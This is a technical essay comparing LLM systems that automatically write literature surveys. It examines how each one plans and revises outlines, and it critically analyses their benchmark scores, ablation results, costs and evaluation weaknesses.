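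Before anyone writes a full section, the survey agent lists the questions readers will have and the comparisons that would answer them, then writes a short trial draft of the whole survey. This shows where sections overlap while they are still easy to change. AutoSurvey's sample outline on emotion recognition listed nearly the same topic twice, and a trial draft would probably have revealed this within a page or two.

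The body sections are written next, in order, and the prompt for each includes the finished text of all the earlier ones. The introduction and conclusion are written last. The three agents then review the survey for up to three rounds, in which the outline agent checks that every section serves its planned purpose and that no two sections overlap. If a problem comes from the structure, the outline agent changes the outline and the survey agent rewrites the affected sections.

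### Scores on 36 topics

Zhang and colleagues tested SurveyWeave on 36 topics in computer science and machine learning for science. Two models scored each survey out of 100 for evidence, coverage, synthesis, new insight and presentation, and the overall score is the average of the five. The table compares SurveyWeave with the five other systems that the researchers ran, all on GPT-6.1 Sol. TargetedRAG calls the model once and gives it the titles and abstracts of 300 papers from SurveyWeave's collection. Codex is a general-purpose coding agent that searched the web.

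| System | Overall | Overall without figures | Perspective beyond earlier surveys | Research agenda | Cost per survey | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 87.5 | 87.8 | 70.8 | 99.3 | $27.82 | 113 |
| SurveyForge | 81.3 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 98.6 | $7.60 | 13 |
| TargetedRAG | 81.1 | 83.5 | 66.7 | 97.2 | $0.40 | 12 |
| Codex | 79.9 | 80.6 | 68.8 | 99.3 | $1.05 | 26 |
| AutoSurvey | 77.8 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 100.0 | $4.39 | 16 |
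| SurveyAgent-HKA | 74.4 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 97.9 | $7.72 | 79 |

SurveyWeave scores 6.2 points higher than SurveyForge, but the lead falls to 3.2 points without the item for figures and tables, which SurveyForge doesn't make.

Much of a survey's quality may come from picking the right papers rather than from elaborate planning. TargetedRAG scores within 6.4 points of SurveyWeave without comparing outlines or revising anything, and it costs about a seventieth as much, though it uses papers that SurveyWeave had already found. When a different judge, Qwen3.5-397B, scored the surveys, SurveyWeave averaged 4.58 out of 5 and TargetedRAG 4.51. SurveyWeave won 15 topics, TargetedRAG won 14, and they tied on 7.

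GPT-6.1 Sol writes the surveys and also gives them their scores for new insight and presentation and most of their score for synthesis. All six systems ran on it, so a bias toward its own prose wouldn't in itself favour SurveyWeave. But SurveyWeave also has GPT-6.1 Sol criticise the text for up to three rounds, which gives it more chances than most of the other systems to remove whatever GPT-6.1 Sol would mark down.

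None of the 14 measures behind the overall score counts generic headings. Qwen's scoring rules lower some marks for surveys with at least 20 headings and four or more stock transitions, such as "building upon", but they don't penalize generic headings.

The closest measure is perspective, which rates whether a survey's organising framework adds anything to earlier human surveys of the topic. SurveyWeave scored 70.8, slightly below AutoSurvey and well below SurveyForge, which plans from human outlines, so comparing three sketches evidently didn't give SurveyWeave the most original framework. But a framework can be specific without being original. If earlier surveys of desalination already follow the water through the plant, another one that does the same could have specific headings and still score badly.

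The other measure of new insight is the research agenda, which covers whether a survey's open problems are specific, important, grounded in the survey and prioritized. Zhang and colleagues also scored two sets of older surveys by other systems. Seven of the eight systems averaged above 90 on this measure, and AutoSurvey got full marks on every topic. A "Future directions" section is the obvious place to earn these marks, and the judge's instructions allow credit for "a familiar useful open question". The agenda is worth 5% of the overall score, so a survey without one could lose 5 points, which is most of SurveyWeave's lead.

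Those marks may be near-perfect because the judge is lenient, or because current models can now write good paragraphs under headings that would fit any subject. If the second explanation is right, such headings are weaker evidence of padding than they used to be.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-6.1 Sol had memorised 23 human-written surveys. The results also give some indication of what the model plans without any sources. When they gave it only a title and asked for the survey's headings, it matched 15.1% of the real top-level headings. It matched 6.2% when they asked it to design an outline for the same title, and 3.0% when they gave it only the topic.

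Those numbers are surprisingly low. "Introduction" and "Conclusion" alone would match a quarter of a human outline with eight top-level headings, so presumably either the test excluded such sections or the model didn't propose them. If the test excluded them, 3.0% is roughly the heading recall without stock sections, which would fit the suspicion that stock sections account for many of the matches in older studies. The low recall doesn't show that the model's other headings were generic, because they could be specific and still differ from the human ones.

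### What the revisions are worth

To find out what the agents' reviews contribute, Zhang and colleagues removed them in different combinations:

| Version | Overall | Evidence | Synthesis | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.5 | 97.8 | 91.0 | 81.3 |
| Outline agent plans once, then stops | 82.5 | 90.9 | 82.5 | 72.5 |
| Paper agent reviews nothing | 81.8 | 90.1 | 83.6 | 73.8 |
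| No agent reviews another's work | 84.0 | 91.0 | 88.1 | 75.0 |

Removing the outline agent's reviews and revisions lowers the overall score by 6 points and the synthesis score by 8.5. The bottom row weakens this as evidence for revising an outline during writing. That version also keeps the outline fixed after planning and removes every other exchange between the agents, yet its synthesis score falls by only 2.9. If the fixed outline alone caused the 8.5-point drop, removing the other exchanges too would be unlikely to make the drop smaller.

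The partly connected versions may do worse because some agents keep raising problems that no agent is left to fix, or the differences may be largely chance. The paper doesn't give the number of topics in this experiment, but the scores suggest there were five. A single survey's scores for presentation and new insight can only take values in steps of 6.25, and all eight averages on those two dimensions are multiples of 1.25, allowing for rounding, which is what five topics would produce. With five topics, one poor survey can move an average by several points. Rescoring the same survey changed its overall score by only 0.8 on average, but that doesn't show how much the score would change if the system wrote the survey again.

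Every version also kept the three candidate outlines and the comparison between them, so the experiment tested only the effect of revision, not whether choosing among three outlines is better than writing one.

That question would be fairly cheap to answer because nobody would need to write a survey. The outline agent and its helpers account for only $1.20 of the $27.82 per survey, while the survey agent costs $12.17 and the paper agent $11.73. A researcher could have the outline agent write a single outline for each of the 36 topics from the same clusters and reports, then compare how often headings recur across topics in those outlines and in the ones that won a comparison.

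The limited human evidence is about the finished surveys. Three of the paper's co-authors rated 25 surveys, knowing which system had written them, and gave an average score of 4.28 out of 5. Their complaints included abrupt changes of topic, missing overviews and the order of the sections, so the comparisons and reviews hadn't fixed every problem with section order.

### Revising the outline between searches

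SurveyWeave revises an outline that is already fairly complete. Other systems start with less and let the outline grow with the research.

At any point, WebWeaver's planner can search, write the outline or stop. After a search, it revises the outline if it judges that the new evidence calls for a change. It can add sections, attach sources or restructure the whole outline, and the new version guides the next searches. On DeepResearch Bench, it went through about 16 rounds of searching per report, saved 112 pages and revised the outline about twice. Writing starts only when the planner stops, and the outline is fixed from then on.

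The published example answers a question about Parkinson's disease. The user asks for the warning signs at each stage, which signs should make a family seek help, and how to make daily life easier for patients who have had deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. After four searches, the planner writes an outline with four main sections. Three closely follow the three parts of the question, and none of the four is called "Background" or "Challenges". The main headings seem to be specific largely because the request is detailed.

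The remaining section covers the surgery itself, starting with who is a suitable candidate and how doctors assess them, although the user had asked about people who have already had the operation. The outline presumably covered candidate selection because the sources did.

*WebWeaver* measures the effect of revision on tasks where the planner wrote three rounds of outlines, generating a report from each round in the same way. From the first round to the third, the reports' scores on DeepResearch Bench rose from 48.85 to 50.82 for comprehensiveness and from 46.33 to 48.35 for insight. GPT-4.1-mini also scored the outlines, and their average rose from 81.9 to 92.3. The report and outline scores use different scales, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

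The outlines' insightfulness scores rose by 10 to 15 points on both benchmarks in the study. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that revision makes an outline less generic, because the criterion rewards outlines that "go beyond common templates". But it also rewards concrete recommendations, real cases, and suitable tables and charts. A planner with three rounds of evidence has more cases to draw on than a planner with one, so the score could rise even if the outline still followed a common template. The extra evidence could also explain why the reports were better.

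IterSurvey, the system in *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow*, revises its outline at more regular points. It condenses each paper into a card listing its contributions, methods and findings, and updates the outline after every batch of cards. When the cards run out, a model proposes new search terms based on the outline and past searches. The process stops when the system has read enough papers and the model judges the outline complete, or when it reaches a maximum. In the paper's experiments, the system consulted 1,000 to 1,200 papers for an outline of at most eight sections. Planning gradually raised the surveys' scores for coverage and structure.

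### Revising the outline while drafting

Writers often realize that a section has no point only when they try to write it. WebWeaver and IterSurvey finalize their outlines before drafting starts, so they can't revise them in response.

*AgentCPM-Report* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between drafting and "deepening". After a broad search, the model writes an outline with only main headings and a short plan for each. It drafts every section, basing its searches on the text so far. Then it reads the whole draft and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it splits the one section "most in need of expansion" into subsections, then researches and writes them. The system allows three levels of headings and at most 12 expansions.

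The researchers compared this with plan-then-write using the same large model, Qwen3-235B. The overall score on DeepResearch Bench rose slightly, from 49.90 to 50.72, with similarly small gains of 1.19 for insight and 0.98 for comprehensiveness. In another test, they made a smaller model that they had trained for the task perform a fixed number of expansions, from 0 to 15. Insight and comprehensiveness improved by nearly 6 points and levelled off at around nine expansions. Each expansion also adds more searching and text, so some of that improvement may be due to length.

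An expansion adds subsections under an existing heading but never renames, merges or deletes one, so if the initial outline contains a generic heading such as "Challenges", the final report will contain it too. Training roughly doubled the number of expansions, and third-level headings rose from 4.9 to 17.3 per report, while main headings stayed at about 6.5.

It could even make matters worse, because a section that is thin for lack of anything particular to say looks much like one that needs expanding. The model can only add subsections to such a section or leave it alone, whereas SurveyWeave may cut or merge a section with too little to support it.

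Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SurveyGen-I*, allow more kinds of change but apply them only to sections that don't exist yet. Before writing, a model rates from 1 to 5 how far each subsection depends on earlier ones. The system keeps only the dependencies rated 5 and uses them to assign each subsection $s$ to a stage:

$$\tau(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ depends on nothing} \\ 1 + \max \tau(s') & \text{over the subsections } s' \text{ that } s \text{ depends on} \end{cases}$$

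In the desalination report, "What sets the minimum energy per cubic metre" could be in stage 0. "Where the brine goes" would be in stage 1 because it relies on that section to explain the effect of recovery. A subsection on choosing a recovery rate would be in stage 2 because it relies on both.

The system writes all the subsections of one stage in parallel. After each stage, a model reads the drafts and can merge, delete, rename or reorder the unwritten subsections, or add new ones. For example, if the energy subsection already covers the brine trade-off, the system can shorten the planned discussion of brine before writing it.

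This works only if the sections depend on each other, and "Applications" and "Challenges" don't. If every section of a stock outline is in stage 0, the system writes them all at once and has nothing left to revise. A model would probably make the conclusion depend on the other sections, but the mechanism still helps least with stock outlines, which most need revision.

When Chen and colleagues switched off plan updates, the average quality score fell from 4.77 to 4.49 out of 5, the structure score from 4.71 to 4.29, and the number of references from 286 to 212. They ran this test in one field, language models, with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and judge. All the quality averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests the test covered seven surveys. If so, the structure scores fell by a net total of three points.

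### Extra calls, rewriting and drift

This revision uses a lot of computation. A SurveyWeave run involves about 34 helpers besides the three agents, and the agents send each other some 200 messages and requests. Each call repeats the agent's growing record of what it has read, so a survey uses 128 million input tokens in total, although 96% of them are repeated text billed at a much lower price. In Li and colleagues' system, doubling the number of expansions nearly doubled the number of passages to write, from 21 to 40 per report.

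Revisions that require rewriting take the most work. If SurveyWeave moves a topic from one section to another after drafting, the paper agent has to match papers to both sections again and the survey agent has to rewrite both. Later sections may also refer to material that is no longer there. SurveyGen-I avoids this work by never changing the structure of sections it has already written, so it can't correct an early section that has the wrong scope.

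An outline that keeps changing can also drift away from the user's request or towards whatever the latest sources discuss. None of these studies measures drift. The closest measure is *AgentCPM-Report*'s score for following the user's instructions, which was 50.13 with a fixed plan and 50.32 with deepening, so it shows no sign of drift. Systems that can restructure an outline more freely have more ways to damage it. LLM×MapReduce-V2's outlines, for example, got worse after too many rounds of revision.

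IterSurvey has an explicit guard. It accepts a new outline only if it is similar enough to the old one:

$$O_{i+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{O}_{i+1} & \text{if } \text{Sim}(O_i, \tilde{O}_{i+1}) \ge \tau \\ O_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $O_i$ is the current outline, $\tilde{O}_{i+1}$ the proposed one and $\tau$ a fixed threshold (unrelated to the stages above).

Suppose similarity were simply the share of headings that stay the same, and the threshold were 0.8. An update that replaced one of eight headings would score 0.875 and pass. One that replaced "Applications", "Challenges" and "Future directions" with three specific headings would score 0.625, and the system would reject it. The guard can't distinguish drift from a thorough improvement, so it protects a bad early outline as much as a good one. The system could still replace the three headings one at a time if separate batches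 of papers happened to prompt each change.

The systems therefore differ a good deal in whether they could ever get rid of a section called "Challenges":

| System | When the outline can change | What could remove "Challenges" |
|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | During planning, drafting and review | A reviewer who finds that it overlaps with other sections, or too few papers |
| WebWeaver | Between searches | The planner's own decision to restructure |
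| IterSurvey | After each batch of papers | A small enough update |
| AgentCPM-Report | After each draft | Nothing |
| SurveyGen-I | After each stage of writing | A revision before the system writes the section |

In IterSurvey, a similar section could come back even after a successful update, because the final step inserts "Future Directions" into the finished outline.
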